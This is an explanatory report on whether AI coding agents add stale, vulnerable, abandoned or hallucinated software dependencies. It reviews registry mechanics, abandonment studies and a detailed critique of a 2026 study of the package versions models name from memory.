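# Do AI coding agents spread abandoned and vulnerable software dependencies?

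## How software dependencies work and where an agent chooses them

A software dependency is third-party code that a program needs to build or run. Dependencies come as packages. Each package bundles code with a name, a version number and a list of the other packages it needs. Authors publish packages to a registry, a public store such as npm (for JavaScript), PyPI (for Python) or Maven Central (for Java). A package manager, a program on the developer's machine, downloads them from there. npm had about 4.9 million packages in October 2024, more than ten times as many as in April 2017 (Mens and Decan, 2024, *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges*).

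Until recently, people decided which of these packages a project would use, but coding agents now make many of those decisions. An agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop until it has finished a task. The program that runs the loop, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, is called the harness. If a developer asks for a script that multiplies large matrices and doesn't mention a package, the agent decides whether to use one, which one, and which version. The model's training data contains little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff, while maintainers keep publishing new releases. People therefore worry that agents add packages that are outdated, unsafe, unmaintained or nonexistent.

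### From the manifest to the installed packages

A project declares its direct dependencies in a manifest, a file such as package.json for npm or requirements.txt for Python. The manifest below is for an invented Python project. Its numpy and numpyfast entries come from an example in *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026), a paper on a tool that checks what agents write into manifests.

```
numpy==1.26.4     # stale
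ecdsa>=0.19       # vulnerable
nose==1.3.7       # abandoned
numpyfast==0.3    # hallucinated
```

The double equals sign makes a pin, which declares one exact version. A range such as `>=0.19` allows version 0.19 and everything later, including releases that do not exist yet.

Even without the imaginary package, this project would install more packages than its manifest lists. The cryptography library ecdsa needs a small package called six, according to its PyPI page, so the package manager installs six as well. This makes six a transitive dependency, meaning the project has it only because another package needs it. Such chains can run several packages deep. Mens and Decan, summarising a study of seven registries, report that most packages with dependencies had few direct ones and many transitive ones. The person or agent editing the manifest doesn't choose these transitive dependencies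 or see their names there.

Most packages on npm and several other registries number their releases by the convention in *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* (SemVer), which gives each version a major, minor and patch number. A maintainer raises the patch number for a release that only fixes bugs, the minor number for one that adds functions without breaking existing code, and the major number for one that may break existing code. Going from numpy 1.26.4 to 2.5.4 crosses a major version, so a developer should expect some repair work. The convention also forbids maintainers from changing a version after its release. If release 1.4.2 of a package has a flaw, the fix arrives as 1.4.3 and helps only the projects that move to it.

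Ranges can make that move automatic. According to npm's guide to versions, `~1.0.4` allows later patch releases, `^1.0.4` also allows later minor releases, and `*` allows any version. The caret form works well if every maintainer follows the numbering convention, but some do not. In one Maven study that Mens and Decan review, almost half of the breaking changes that came with upgrades coincided with violations of the convention. Developers can protect themselves by pinning exact versions or capping the range, but then they also stop receiving fixes.

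Since a range can yield different versions on different days, package managers also keep a lockfile. According to npm's *package-lock.json* page, this file describes the exact tree that npm installed, including transitive packages, so that colleagues and servers get an identical one. Lockfiles make agents' choices harder to measure, because a manifest can look current when the installed version is out of date. Suppose the manifest has `^7.0.0`, the lockfile has 7.0.2, and 7.3.0 has since come out. A plain `npm install` still installs 7.0.2, because that version satisfies the range.

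npm does not publish the lockfile, package-lock.json, with a package and ignores it anywhere except in the root project. So when a project is itself a package, its users get the pins and ranges in its manifest, not the versions its developers tested.

### Four different faults

Sharma and colleagues call a dependency stale when its declaration does not fetch the latest stable release, which for numpy was 2.5.4 in autumn 2026. The test applies to the whole declaration, not just the version number, so when the latest stable release of the web library requests is 2.34.2, `requests==2.31.0` is stale but `requests>=2.31.0` is not. A range with an upper limit can also be stale. For example, `pandas<3` excludes pandas 3.0.6.

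Staleness matters mainly because an old version lacks the security fixes in later ones. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2015 finding that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. This correlation across whole systems doesn't show that any particular old version is dangerous. A version with no advisory against it is safe as far as anyone knows, however many releases have followed it.

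Sometimes the old version is the better choice. In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, an npm package, handed it over to someone who then added code for stealing cryptocurrency. Projects that had pinned a release from before the handover were out of date, but the malicious code did not reach them. Some developers now use a cooldown, a rule that keeps the package manager from installing a release until it is some days old. Others need an old version because the newest one will not run on, for example, their version of Java.

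The ecdsa line is not stale, because it allows the newest release, 0.19.2, which piwheels' *ecdsa* page dates to 26 March 2026. It is still vulnerable, because a published security advisory covers that release.

An advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw and identifies the versions that contain it. Many flaws get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number from a catalogue that covers software of every kind. The Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format is narrower and easier for programs to use. It ties each advisory to package versions or specific source code commits, so a tool can automatically check a line of a manifest against it. *Getting to know the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format* (Chang and Catlin, 2023) reported 44,000 advisories in this format by May 2023.

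One of the advisories in this format, OSV's *GHSA-wj6h-64fc-37mp* (2024), concerns the ecdsa library. An attacker who can time the library while it makes signatures may be able to work out the private key. The affected range starts at version 0 and has no end because the maintainers consider such attacks out of scope and plan no fix. On the library's PyPI page, they advise against using it in production. Since no upgrade removes the flaw, a developer with real data to protect has to change packages.

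The same flaw has a CVE entry that gives a different range of affected versions from OSV's. *CVE-2024-23342*, in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists "0.18.0 and prior". That was accurate in January 2024, when 0.18.0 was the newest stable release, but 0.19.0 followed in April. Read literally today, the NVD range excludes 0.19.2, while OSV's open-ended range includes it. A study's count of vulnerable choices therefore depends partly on which database it uses.

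Whether a version is known to be vulnerable also depends on the date, because an advisory can be published years after the version's release, even though its code hasn't changed. *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only advisories that were already public when an agent or a person proposed the change. It also measures how large an upgrade a project needs to escape the flaw, since a patch upgrade takes much less work than a major one.

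Such counts do not measure whether a flaw matters in a particular project. For example, the timing attack on ecdsa does not affect signature checking, so a program that only checks signatures is not exposed to it, but the ecdsa line in its manifest still counts as vulnerable.

The testing tool nose passes both of these tests. Version 1.3.7 is the latest release, and the *nose vulnerabilities* page from Snyk, a company that sells security tools, lists no known security issues. But that release dates from 2 June 2015, according to CERN's *nose 1.3.7* (2015), a copy of the registry listing, and Snyk reports 402 open issues and no commits for nine years. The developers write in nose's documentation that the project has been in maintenance mode for several years and that new projects should consider other tools. Any security hole found in nose now would probably not be fixed.

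Abandonment is harder to establish than staleness, which takes only a comparison of two version numbers. A long period without updates may mean that the maintainers have left, or that a small package is finished and works. Researchers define abandonment differently, so a figure for abandoned packages means little without the definition used. Registry metadata can also mislead, since nose is still labelled "Production/Stable". npm's *Deprecating and undeprecating packages or package versions* explains that maintainers can deprecate a package, which marks it publicly as one to avoid and shows a warning in the terminal at each installation. The package stays available. Maintainers who drift away may never deprecate their packages.

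Models sometimes invent plausible package names. Suppose a model suggests numpyfast, which does not exist on PyPI. An attempt to install it fails, but somebody could register the name. PyPI describes itself as "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them", and an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish malicious code under one of them. This is called slopsquatting, and it is related to the older trick of registering misspellings of popular names. If an attacker registered numpyfast, it would have a recent release and no advisory until someone noticed the malicious code. An automated check of release dates and advisories would find less wrong with it than with nose.

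### Two routes into the manifest

An agent can write the manifest directly, in which case the model supplies the version number, often from memory. It can also run a package manager command that gets the number from the registry. According to npm's manual, `npm install sax` normally fetches the release that the registry marks as latest. The command also records the dependency in package.json and updates the lockfile.

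Using the package manager's command does not guarantee that the agent looks up the version, though. In `npm install react@19.3.1`, the version number still comes from the model. npm will reject a version that nobody has published, but it will install an old one. Conversely, an agent can query Maven Central for the current release and then type that number into the file by hand. The important question is whether the agent consulted the registry before the number went into the manifest. Some dependencies have no native command to fill them in, so the agent has to look up the version on its own initiative. One example is GitHub Actions, the automation system of the code-hosting site GitHub, which takes its dependencies from lines such as `actions/checkout@v4` in a workflow file.

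A lookup can miss the latest release. Given only a package name, npm may skip it in favor of one compatible with the machine's version of Node.js, the program that runs the JavaScript. A cooldown hides recent releases, and some search services lag behind the registries they index.

The larger limitation is that a lookup supplies only the version, and the package name still comes from the model. In the invented manifest, the name is the problem in three of the four lines. Running `uv add numpy`, a command of the Python package manager uv that finds the newest release and writes it into the manifest, would have prevented the stale numpy line. The same command for ecdsa or nose selects the releases that the project already has, because no newer ones exist. For numpyfast the command fails, but this protects the project only until someone registers the name.

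### Four claims to test

The question of whether agents spread bad dependencies contains four claims:

1. Models remember old packages and versions.
2. Agents act on that memory.
3. The result is worse than what human developers do.
4. The bad choice persists and reaches other projects.

Researchers can test a model's memory by asking it for packages and versions without giving it any tools, then comparing its answers with the registry. The answers are unlikely to all be current, because the model's training data stops at a cutoff date. The open questions are how old the answers are, how often a security advisory covers them, and whether models also favour abandoned packages. An agent with a poor memory may still write a good manifest, because it can query the registry with one command. To find out whether it does, researchers need to give agents real tasks and the usual tools, then inspect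 the dependencies in the resulting files.

Agents are hard to compare fairly with human developers. In a study of 4,600 GitHub projects that Mens and Decan cite, 81.5% had outdated dependencies. Most of those dependencies presumably became outdated as new releases came out, whereas an agent can add a version that is already years old. A fair comparison has to look at the versions people and agents choose at the time they choose them. Even then, the two may be doing different tasks. A developer who opens a pull request (a proposed change to a shared code base) to patch a known vulnerability will look good next to an agent setting up a new application. Partly for this reason, Singla and colleagues treat their human pull requests as context for the agents' figures and not as a control group.

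Dependabot and similar bots open pull requests that raise old versions, so a stale pin may last only days in a project that uses one. But they have no newer release to propose for an abandoned package such as nose. A bad dependency in a private web application affects only that application, but one in a published library's manifest becomes a transitive dependency of every project that uses the library, until the library's maintainers change it. Mens and Decan describe research on npm in which fixes for vulnerable packages came quickly but took a long time to reach the packages that depended on them. The main reasons for the delay were overly strict version constraints and unmaintained packages, and an agent can add to both problems when it writes a library's manifest from memory.

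## Abandoned packages: how common they are and whether models choose them

An abandoned package still installs and works at first, but nobody will fix its security holes, a new version of the language may break it, and an attacker may target it. Vaidya, De Carli and colleagues (2019), in *Security Issues in Language-based Sofware Ecosystems*, note that event-stream was popular but unmaintained when the attacker offered to help with it, and that the malicious code went unnoticed for 46 days. A backdoor in mailparser, another popular npm package without active maintenance, lasted 20 days. The paper's eight incidents are too few to show that attackers deliberately look for such packages, but doing so would make sense, since fewer people check the changes.

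### Counting abandoned packages

Vaidya and colleagues counted a package as abandoned if it had no release in the last 12 months. In data from December 2018 and January 2019, about 496,000 of npm's 801,000 packages (about 61%) and 57% of PyPI's 130,000 packages met this test. They say this overestimates abandonment because it includes finished packages, but they considered the distinction between finished and abandoned packages too ambiguous to draw.

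By a stricter test, 25% of PyPI packages (103,733 of 415,151) were inactive in early 2023. In *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2024) called a package inactive only if it had gone a year without a commit (a recorded change to its source code) and was overdue for a release. They predicted each package's next release from the gaps between its earlier ones, giving recent gaps more weight, so a package that used to come out every two months was overdue much sooner than one that came out every two years.

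The drop from 57% to 25% reflects both the different definitions and the growth of PyPI, which tripled in size between the two snapshots. The 25% also slightly understates inactivity, because Zhong and colleagues collected commits only from GitHub, where 287,624 of the packages had a repository. The inactive packages make up 36% of those.

The figure is far lower if it includes only packages whose maintainers have announced that they stopped maintaining them. Zhong and colleagues looked for GitHub repositories that their owners had archived, which makes them read-only, and for written notices on inactive packages. They found 9,173 deprecated packages, about 2% of the registry. (They report this as 1% of the inactive packages, but their own counts put it nearer 9%.) At the time, PyPI had no formal way to deprecate a whole package, so maintainers who announced it mostly put a note on the project's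 home page. The researchers also wrote to the developers of 2,000 inactive packages without a notice and got 118 answers. Over half of those who answered said that their package was deprecated, yet 75.4% had no plans to announce anything. The response rate was low, but the answers suggest that a search for announcements misses most abandoned packages.

Many of the packages these studies count never had many users. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) reports that about one in four libraries in Maven Central does not survive past the year of its creation. On npm, only 36,164 of 1,063,835 packages reached 10,000 downloads in any month between 2015 and 2020. Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues studied only those 36,164 packages in *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, and they preferred missing some abandoned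 packages to labeling maintained ones as abandoned.

They counted a package as abandoned if it had an explicit notice (an archived repository, a "no maintenance intended" badge, or a phrase such as "no longer maintained" near the top of the README, the project's introductory page) or if its activity stopped suddenly. A sudden stop meant at least two years with ten or more contributor actions in each, followed by two years with none. They tried allowing a little activity in the inactive period, for example three commits a year, but the test then caught too many finished packages that still got occasional upkeep.

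Of the 28,100 packages left after filtering, 4,108 (15%) became abandoned within the six years. The true share is probably higher. The filter removed 7,124 packages that never had more than ten contributor actions in a year, and some of those may already have been abandoned. The silence test needs two years of data on each side, so it could detect abandonment only in the middle two years of the six. The notice test can also miss packages because the researchers searched for only five phrases. The "maintenance mode" notice for nose, for example, matches none of them.

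The 15% figure is probably the most useful of these for judging what agents install, because a model is more likely to suggest a package that many people have used than one of the million that few have. The figure is old, and more of those packages have presumably lost their maintainers since 2020. Most maintainers of the most popular npm packages are still around, though. *What About Our Bug?* covers 30,340 bug reports on 500 of the most depended-upon packages and reports that the median project's responsiveness is 70%.

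Comparing version numbers misses all of this, as it does with nose. *MALTA* (2026) proposes splitting the usual measure of outdatedness into "resolvable" lag, for packages where an update would help, and "terminal" lag, for abandoned ones. It also proposes checking maintenance activity alongside version numbers.

### How projects respond

Miller and colleagues then looked for projects that depended on the 4,108 packages. They randomly sampled 60,000 of about two million candidates on GitHub and scaled up the results. They estimate that about 283,000 projects depended directly on one of the packages when its maintainers stopped, and that about 78,000 of those had commits afterwards, so somebody was there to respond. That is an average of only 19 active projects per package. The estimate leaves out private code and projects that had the package only as a transitive dependency.

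Of the 2,288 active projects in the sample, 419 (18%) had removed the abandoned package by September 2023, taking 13.5 months on average. In the same analysis of two other events, about 17% of projects installed an ordinary update and 44% installed a security patch, excluding projects whose version ranges let the new release in automatically. Developers apparently treat abandonment about as urgently as a routine update. But version ranges handled 33% of the updates and 70% of the security patches automatically, and they can't remove an abandoned package.

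Projects removed abandoned packages faster if the maintainers had said that they were leaving. At any given time, a project was 1.58 times as likely to drop a package with an explicit notice as one that had just gone silent (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). This analysis controls for features of the dependent projects, such as their age, size and how current their other dependencies were, but not for features of the packages. Part of the difference may arise because maintainers who post a notice also point to a replacement. On PyPI that can't explain much, because only 8.7% of the notices that Zhong and colleagues found named an alternative.

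Many developers never see the deprecation notice. Zhong and colleagues surveyed developers whose packages depended on a deprecated one, at least six months after the announcement. Two-thirds of the 106 who answered didn't know about the deprecation, and over two-thirds said they rarely or never checked whether their dependencies were still maintained.

Developers who know a package is abandoned don't always act, and they may be right not to. For *We Feel Like We're Winging It* (2023), Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu interviewed 33 developers whose dependencies had been abandoned. Some had strict rules about removing such packages, while others waited for something to break. Many had trouble telling whether a project was abandoned. For *Designing Abandabot*, Miller, He and colleagues later interviewed 22 maintainers about when abandonment matters. They found that it depended mainly on how deeply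 the package was built into the project, whether alternatives existed, how important its function was, and outside pressures on the project.

All of this concerns projects that already used the package when its maintainers left. For agents, the question is how often they add a package that is already abandoned. People do this too. Miller and colleagues remark that many projects adopted packages after abandonment, possibly knowing that no updates would come, but they give no figure, so a rate for agents would have no human rate to be compared with.

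### Which libraries models choose

When a prompt doesn't name a library, language models mostly choose old and popular ones. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an external library without saying which. All eight used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib most. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions don't use it. Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries, about as many as the 34 in the reference solutions, although the paper emphasizes how few the models used.

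Their test with new projects is more informative, because most of a project's dependencies are chosen when it is set up. The researchers asked each model 100 times for the initial code of each of five kinds of project. For the database project, every model used the library SQLAlchemy in at least 99 of its 100 answers. The models also chose established libraries over rivals whose GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) were growing faster. The researchers didn't check whether anyone still maintained the libraries.

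Such a habit could reinforce itself. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) reports tests of six models on pairs of libraries with similar functions. In 11.17% of the pairs, the models wrote significantly better code for one library than for the other. If developers move to the libraries that models handle well, those libraries will accumulate more example code. An abandoned package with a decade of examples could benefit at the expense of its maintained successor, though the study didn't test that case.

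*Is ChatGPT a Good Software Librarian?* (Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and colleagues, 2024) compared the libraries GPT-3.5 Turbo used to answer 10,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with those in the accepted human answers.

| Median for third-party libraries | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | 430 | 23.5 |
| Age in months | 159 | 125.1 |
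| Releases per month of age | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| SourceRank (a quality score) | 22 | 12 |

On these figures the model chose better-kept libraries than people did. There are a few reasons to discount them:

- The release rate divides all releases by the package's whole age. A package with 30 releases in its first five years and none in the next five would score 0.25, above the model's median.
- The human answers are old. One of the questions is about urllib2, a module that exists only in Python 2, while the researchers collected the library data in February 2024. The libraries had years to decay in between.
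- The medians count each library once, however often it appears. People used 720 different third-party libraries and the model 437, so the human list has a longer tail of obscure ones.

The results are still evidence against the claim that models choose abandoned packages and people don't. It is less clear whether preferring popular libraries helps models avoid abandoned ones. Vaidya and colleagues expected popular packages to be abandoned less often, but their data didn't support this, though it included few very popular packages. Miller and colleagues found that abandoned and maintained packages had similar download peaks and star counts, and a package keeps its stars after its maintainer leaves. NumPy and pandas are clearly still maintained, so the libraries models choose most are safe in this respect. The risk is probably greater for narrower tasks, where the best-known package may have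 stopped being maintained years ago, as nose did.

*Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. Li and Gao gave four models 419,128 prompts built from Stack Overflow questions and looked up the packages in the answers. The registries for JavaScript, PHP and Perl let a program check whether a package's maintainers have marked it as deprecated. The share of deprecated packages was 2.59% for Llama-3.1-8b, 3.05% for Llama-3.1-sonar, 3.71% for GPT-4o-mini and 4.69% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also found many npm packages that their owners had since deleted.

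Models recommend deprecated packages a few times in every hundred, but it's hard to say more than that. Li and Gao had no human answers for comparison. Their check covers only packages officially marked as deprecated, so it misses those whose maintainers left without marking them, and it excludes Python entirely. Half of the prompts asked directly for one package or for five, and a model that has to name five will include lower-ranked choices than one that needs a single library to solve a problem. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and could not install anything, whereas an agent that ran `npm install` on one of these packages would get the deprecation warning in its terminal.

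### Deprecated functions inside maintained packages

Much research on "deprecated" code from models is about single functions that a library's maintainers have replaced, rather than abandoned packages. For example, PyTorch is actively maintained, but its maintainers deprecated the function `torch.gels` in 2019 in favour of `torch.lstsq`, which they deprecated in 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. A developer who gets an old function name from a model can usually fix it by editing a line, whereas a developer with an abandoned package has to find another package and rewrite the code around it.

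Both faults may arise, however, because old code stays in use after it becomes obsolete. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries, along with 28,125 real functions from public code that call one or the other. They cut each function off just before the call and had seven models write the next line. In 77% to 91% of cases, the models used neither member of the pair. When they did use one, they chose the deprecated function 25% to 37% of the time, depending on the model.

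The surrounding code mattered far more than the choice of model. The models used the deprecated call in 70% to 90% of cases when the original function had used it, and in 9% to 18% when the original had used the replacement. Wang and colleagues also checked the probabilities that the six open models gave to each name, and found that the models rated the old call as more likely when given old code and the new call as more likely when given new code. By analogy, an agent might well write another nose test in a repository full of them, and might not in an empty folder, but the experiment didn't test this because it never varied the package.

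The deprecated share also differed a lot between libraries. It was below about 20% for NumPy and between 50% and 70% for PyTorch. The researchers attributed this partly to how much a change altered the surrounding code. When PyTorch's maintainers moved a group of functions to a new location and changed nothing else, the code before the call gave the models little indication of which version to use.

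Giving a model the right information only partly helps. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries made after the models' training data ended. Each prompt described a change and asked for an example of the new usage. The models adopted the change in 74.64% of cases, and 42.55% of those examples ran. With the full documentation in the prompt, the share that ran rose to 66.36%. When a model failed to adopt a change, it left the function out more often (42.1% of cases) than it fell back on the old one out of habit (16.4%).

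Those 11 models were small or old by current standards, the best known being GPT-4o-mini. *LibEvoBench* (2026) includes the newer GPT-5.1. Describing the function in the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points across all models. Adding the library's version changed the models' answers, but they were right about as often as before.

Tests don't reliably catch deprecated calls, because many of them still run. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) tested migration tasks where a deprecated function would still work, and one method solved 80.49% of them if any working call counted but 50.00% if only current calls did. Abandoned packages are even harder to catch with tests because they have no new releases, so their behaviour stays the same until something around them changes. A deprecated function eventually prints a warning or disappears in a new release, and an agent that runs its code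 will notice.

### An experiment that would measure it

None of these studies counts how often a coding agent with a terminal and access to a registry adds an abandoned package. Two plans come close. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, propose scoring whether agents reuse the packages a project already has, avoid unnecessary additions, and select versions that meet security and policy rules. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) is the protocol for a study of which libraries two agentic tools choose when their instructions tell them to use an external one. It includes a check on whether more than half of the choices go to the same library. These measures would not show whether anyone still maintains the library.

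A direct test could start from packages with known abandonment dates, like those that Miller and colleagues identified. For each one that has a maintained alternative, the researchers would write a task that either package could solve, without naming them. For example, an agent could complete "Add unit tests to this Python project" with nose or its maintained alternative, pytest. Test tools are a sensible place to look because the new dependencies in agents' real pull requests are mostly testing and developer tools, according to *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025). Agents would do each task several times with their usual tools, and the researchers would then check the manifest to see which package they had used. Asking the agents which package they recommend would not be enough, because Twist and colleagues found that models' recommendations were a weak guide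 to what the same models used in code.

Several comparisons would have to be part of the design:

- **With and without tools.** The same model should also do the tasks without a registry or terminal, so that its memory can be told apart from what it looks up.
- **Empty and existing projects.** Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a repository already built on abandoned packages will draw more of them.
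- **Announced and silent abandonment.** If agents avoid packages that set off npm's deprecation warning but install those whose maintainers left quietly, better memory would not help them much, and better registry data would.
- **Agents and people.** Developers should do the same tasks in the same month, since people also adopt abandoned packages and the right baseline is not zero.

The definition of abandonment would also limit the test. It requires two years of silence or a notice from the maintainers, so the researchers could not yet classify a package whose maintainers left last spring without posting a notice. They would have to use older cases, which a model's training data is most likely to cover.

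The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose 2% of the packages people add are abandoned, compared with 3% of those agents add. To detect that difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 3,800 added packages from each group, and more if many came from the same tasks. They would need far fewer runs if every task offered a known abandoned package. Researchers could then test whether agents choose such packages more often than people do, but they couldn't measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

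## Tests of the versions that models name from memory

Old versions are easier to test for than abandoned packages, because a program can check a model's answers against a registry and an advisory database. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, did this with ten models on PinTrace, their set of 1,000 Python programming questions. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who tested deprecated functions.) Each model answered once, without tools such as a terminal or a registry, so the results reflect memory alone.

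### How the study worked

The questions come from Stack Overflow and date from January 2020 to January 2026. Each has an accepted answer whose code imports a third-party library. The researchers kept only libraries with at least one advisory in the OSV database, then sampled the questions so that no library would dominate. The final set covers 267 libraries, led by pandas (142 tasks), numpy (123), django (88), flask (61) and requests (56). Three-quarters of the questions date from 2020 to 2022, and only 40 date from 2025. Because the set excludes libraries without advisories, the vulnerability rates are probably higher than for a random sample of Python code.

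Each model answered every question twice, under two prompts. The inline prompt asked for a version in a comment beside each import:

```
import requests  # version==2.31.0
```

The manifest prompt asked for the code and a requirements.txt file listing each dependency with a version.

A program then extracted the libraries and versions from each answer. It checked whether each version existed on PyPI and looked it up in an index of advisories built from OSV. It then installed all the versions in a fresh Python 3.12 environment and ran a type checker, a tool that flags calls to functions the installed version doesn't have. Stack Overflow questions have no tests to run, so the researchers also used 724 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark with a test suite for each task.

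One rule in this process affects how the results should be read. When a model mentioned a library without giving a version, the program filled in the latest release on PyPI as of February 2026. The metrics include these filled-in versions. Let $L$ be all the references to third-party libraries in a model's answers. $L_S$ contains the references where the model gave a version. $L_V$ contains those whose version, named or filled in, exists on PyPI. $L_U$ contains the members of $L_V$ with at least one known CVE. Then

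$$\rho_S = \frac{|L_S|}{|L|} \qquad \rho_V = \frac{|L_V|}{|L|} \qquad \rho_U = \frac{|L_U|}{|L_V|}$$

are the rates at which references carry a version, resolve to a real release, and resolve to a vulnerable one. The study's main figure is the share of tasks with at least one vulnerable version:

$$\tau_U = \frac{\text{tasks with at least one reference in } L_U}{\text{all tasks}}$$

Both $\rho_U$ and $\tau_U$ can therefore count a version that the model never named.

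### Which versions the models named

How often a model gave a version depended mostly on the prompt. With the inline prompt, the ten models gave versions for 27% to 95% of references, and seven of them did so for more than 70%. With the manifest prompt, the range was 6% to 59%, even though that prompt asked for versions. GPT-5.4 fell from 95.18% with the inline prompt to 6.45% with the manifest prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also below 16% with the manifest prompt.

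A requirements.txt file that lists only package names can't contain outdated versions, so in Python a model's memory for version numbers may do little harm unless somebody asks for a version. Some other formats more or less require a version, such as GitHub Actions workflows.

Wang, Wu and colleagues report that 2,998 of 26,691 inline references (11%) had a version that matched no published release, with 7% to 16% for individual models. Of these, 2,757 look like normal version numbers for the library but were never released. A typical case is opencv-python 4.8.0, where several models dropped the last part of a four-part version number such as 4.8.0.74. In the other 241, the model confused the name a program imports with the name on PyPI.

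The 11% understates how often a named version is wrong, because the denominator includes references without a version. By the rates in the study's main table, only about 20,000 of the inline references named a version, which puts the share of nonexistent releases closer to 14%. The correction matters most for Qwen3-30B, which has the study's lowest error rate, 7%, but named versions for only 27% of its references. As many as a quarter of those versions may be wrong.

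The paper also cites an industry analysis of 36,870 upgrade recommendations from language models, in which 28% of the suggested versions did not exist. Recommending an upgrade is probably harder, since the model has to name a release newer than the current one and may know little about newer releases.

When the models named real versions, they mostly named the same few. Across all ten models, 75% of the versions given for the requests library were 2.31.0, although PyPI has more than 50 releases of it. For djangorestframework, 73% were 3.14.0. For numpy, 43% were 1.24.3, and for django, 43% were 4.2.0.

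These releases were old even by the standard of the models' own training data. For each model, the researchers took the median release date of the versions it named inline and compared it with the model's knowledge cutoff. The median was 9 to 31 months older than the cutoff. They give enough detail on five models to work out the dates:

| Model | Cutoff used in the study | Median release date | Months behind cutoff | Months old in February 2026 |
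|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | April 2024 | July 2023 | 9 | 31 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | about April 2024 | about 16 | about 22 |
| Qwen3-30B | December 2024 | May 2023 | 19 | 33 |
| Qwen3-235B | December 2024 | March 2023 | 21 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | January 2026 | June 2023 | 31 | 32 |

The last column matters more to a project that uses the versions a model names. Kimi-K2.5 has the shortest lag and Qwen3.5-397B the longest, but the median versions they name came out a month apart, so a developer in February 2026 would have got about equally old software from either.

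### Vulnerable versions

Under the inline prompt, 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks had at least one version with a known CVE. Of the vulnerable versions, 63% to 75% were rated Critical or High. The researchers compare this with the whole OSV collection for PyPI, where 29% of flaws have such a rating. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 29% is a share of individual flaws, while each version gets a single rating however many flaws it has. Some versions have many (cryptography 41.0.3 has seven).

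The models did not specify all of the versions that the researchers attribute to them. The most common version in the researchers' list is django 6.0.1, which appears 400 times, across all ten models. According to Django (2026), it came out on 6 January 2026, after nine of the ten models' cutoffs. GPT-5.4's cutoff is August 2025, and the researchers state that it named no version released after its cutoff, so its django 6.0.1 entries must come from the rule that fills in the latest release.

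The rule also explains why this version appears for all ten models, since the program filled in the same release for each. Flask 3.1.2, which appears for at least nine models, probably got onto the list the same way. It was the last release before 3.1.3, which fixed the flaw.

The study probably marked some "latest releases" as vulnerable because its list of releases was a few weeks older than its advisories. It treated Django 6.0.1 as the latest version, but Django released 6.0.2, which fixes six security flaws in 6.0.1, on 3 February. The Flask advisory dates from 19 February in GitLab's *CVE-2026-27205* (2026) and from 21 February in OSV's *CVE-2026-27205* (2026). The list of releases therefore seems to date from before 3 February, and the advisories from late February. A model that wrote plain `django` was assigned 6.0.1 and marked as using a vulnerable dependency, while a developer who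 installed the package in the last week of February would have got a fixed release.

The published counts put a lower bound on this effect, which is large under the manifest prompt. With that prompt, GPT-5.4 made 2,728 references and gave a version for 6.45% of them, or about 176, but the study counts 427 vulnerable versions. Even if all 176 were vulnerable, the other 251 (59%) must come from the fill-in rule.

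Under the inline prompt, the main finding holds at least for the models that nearly always gave a version. GPT-5.4 left out the version in about 115 inline references, and 462 of its 1,000 tasks had a vulnerable reference. Even if each of those 115 was the only vulnerable reference in its task, 347 tasks would remain. So GPT-5.4 itself named a version with a known flaw in at least 34.7% of tasks. The same calculation gives 36% for Qwen3.5-397B. Qwen3-30B's figure of 36.7%, the lowest in the published range, is much less certain because nearly three-quarters of its references had no version.

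The late advisories inflate the count in another way. GitLab lists all Flask versions before 3.1.3 as affected, so by late February every Flask release that any of the models could have learned about counted as vulnerable. The flaw matters only behind certain caching proxies, and OSV rates its severity low. The six Django flaws affected all three supported branches (4.2, 5.2 and 6.0), according to Django. Django and Flask account for up to 149 of the 1,000 tasks, and on those tasks a model that perfectly remembered the newest release before its cutoff would have done no better. This is a reason to prefer Singla and colleagues' rule of counting only advisories that were already public.

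The same mismatch casts doubt on the study's claim that upgrading within a major version rarely helps. The researchers found 1,289 distinct vulnerable versions and report that only 63 (5%) had a release without any CVE in the same major series. Django 4.2.28 and 6.0.2 are such releases for Django 4.2.0 and 6.0.1, but a list of releases that ended before 3 February would not include them.

### Failed installations

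Many answers failed at installation or in later checks, before their versions could cause harm. Under the inline prompt, the code for only 20% to 63% of the PinTrace tasks both installed and passed the type checker. All ten models' answers failed most often at installation. GPT-5.4 had the fewest such failures (124 tasks) and Qwen3-235B had the most (472). On BigCodeBench, nine of the ten models passed the tests in fewer than 20% of tasks when they gave versions inline. With a manifest, where most versions were the latest release, all ten passed the tests in 30% to 51% of tasks.

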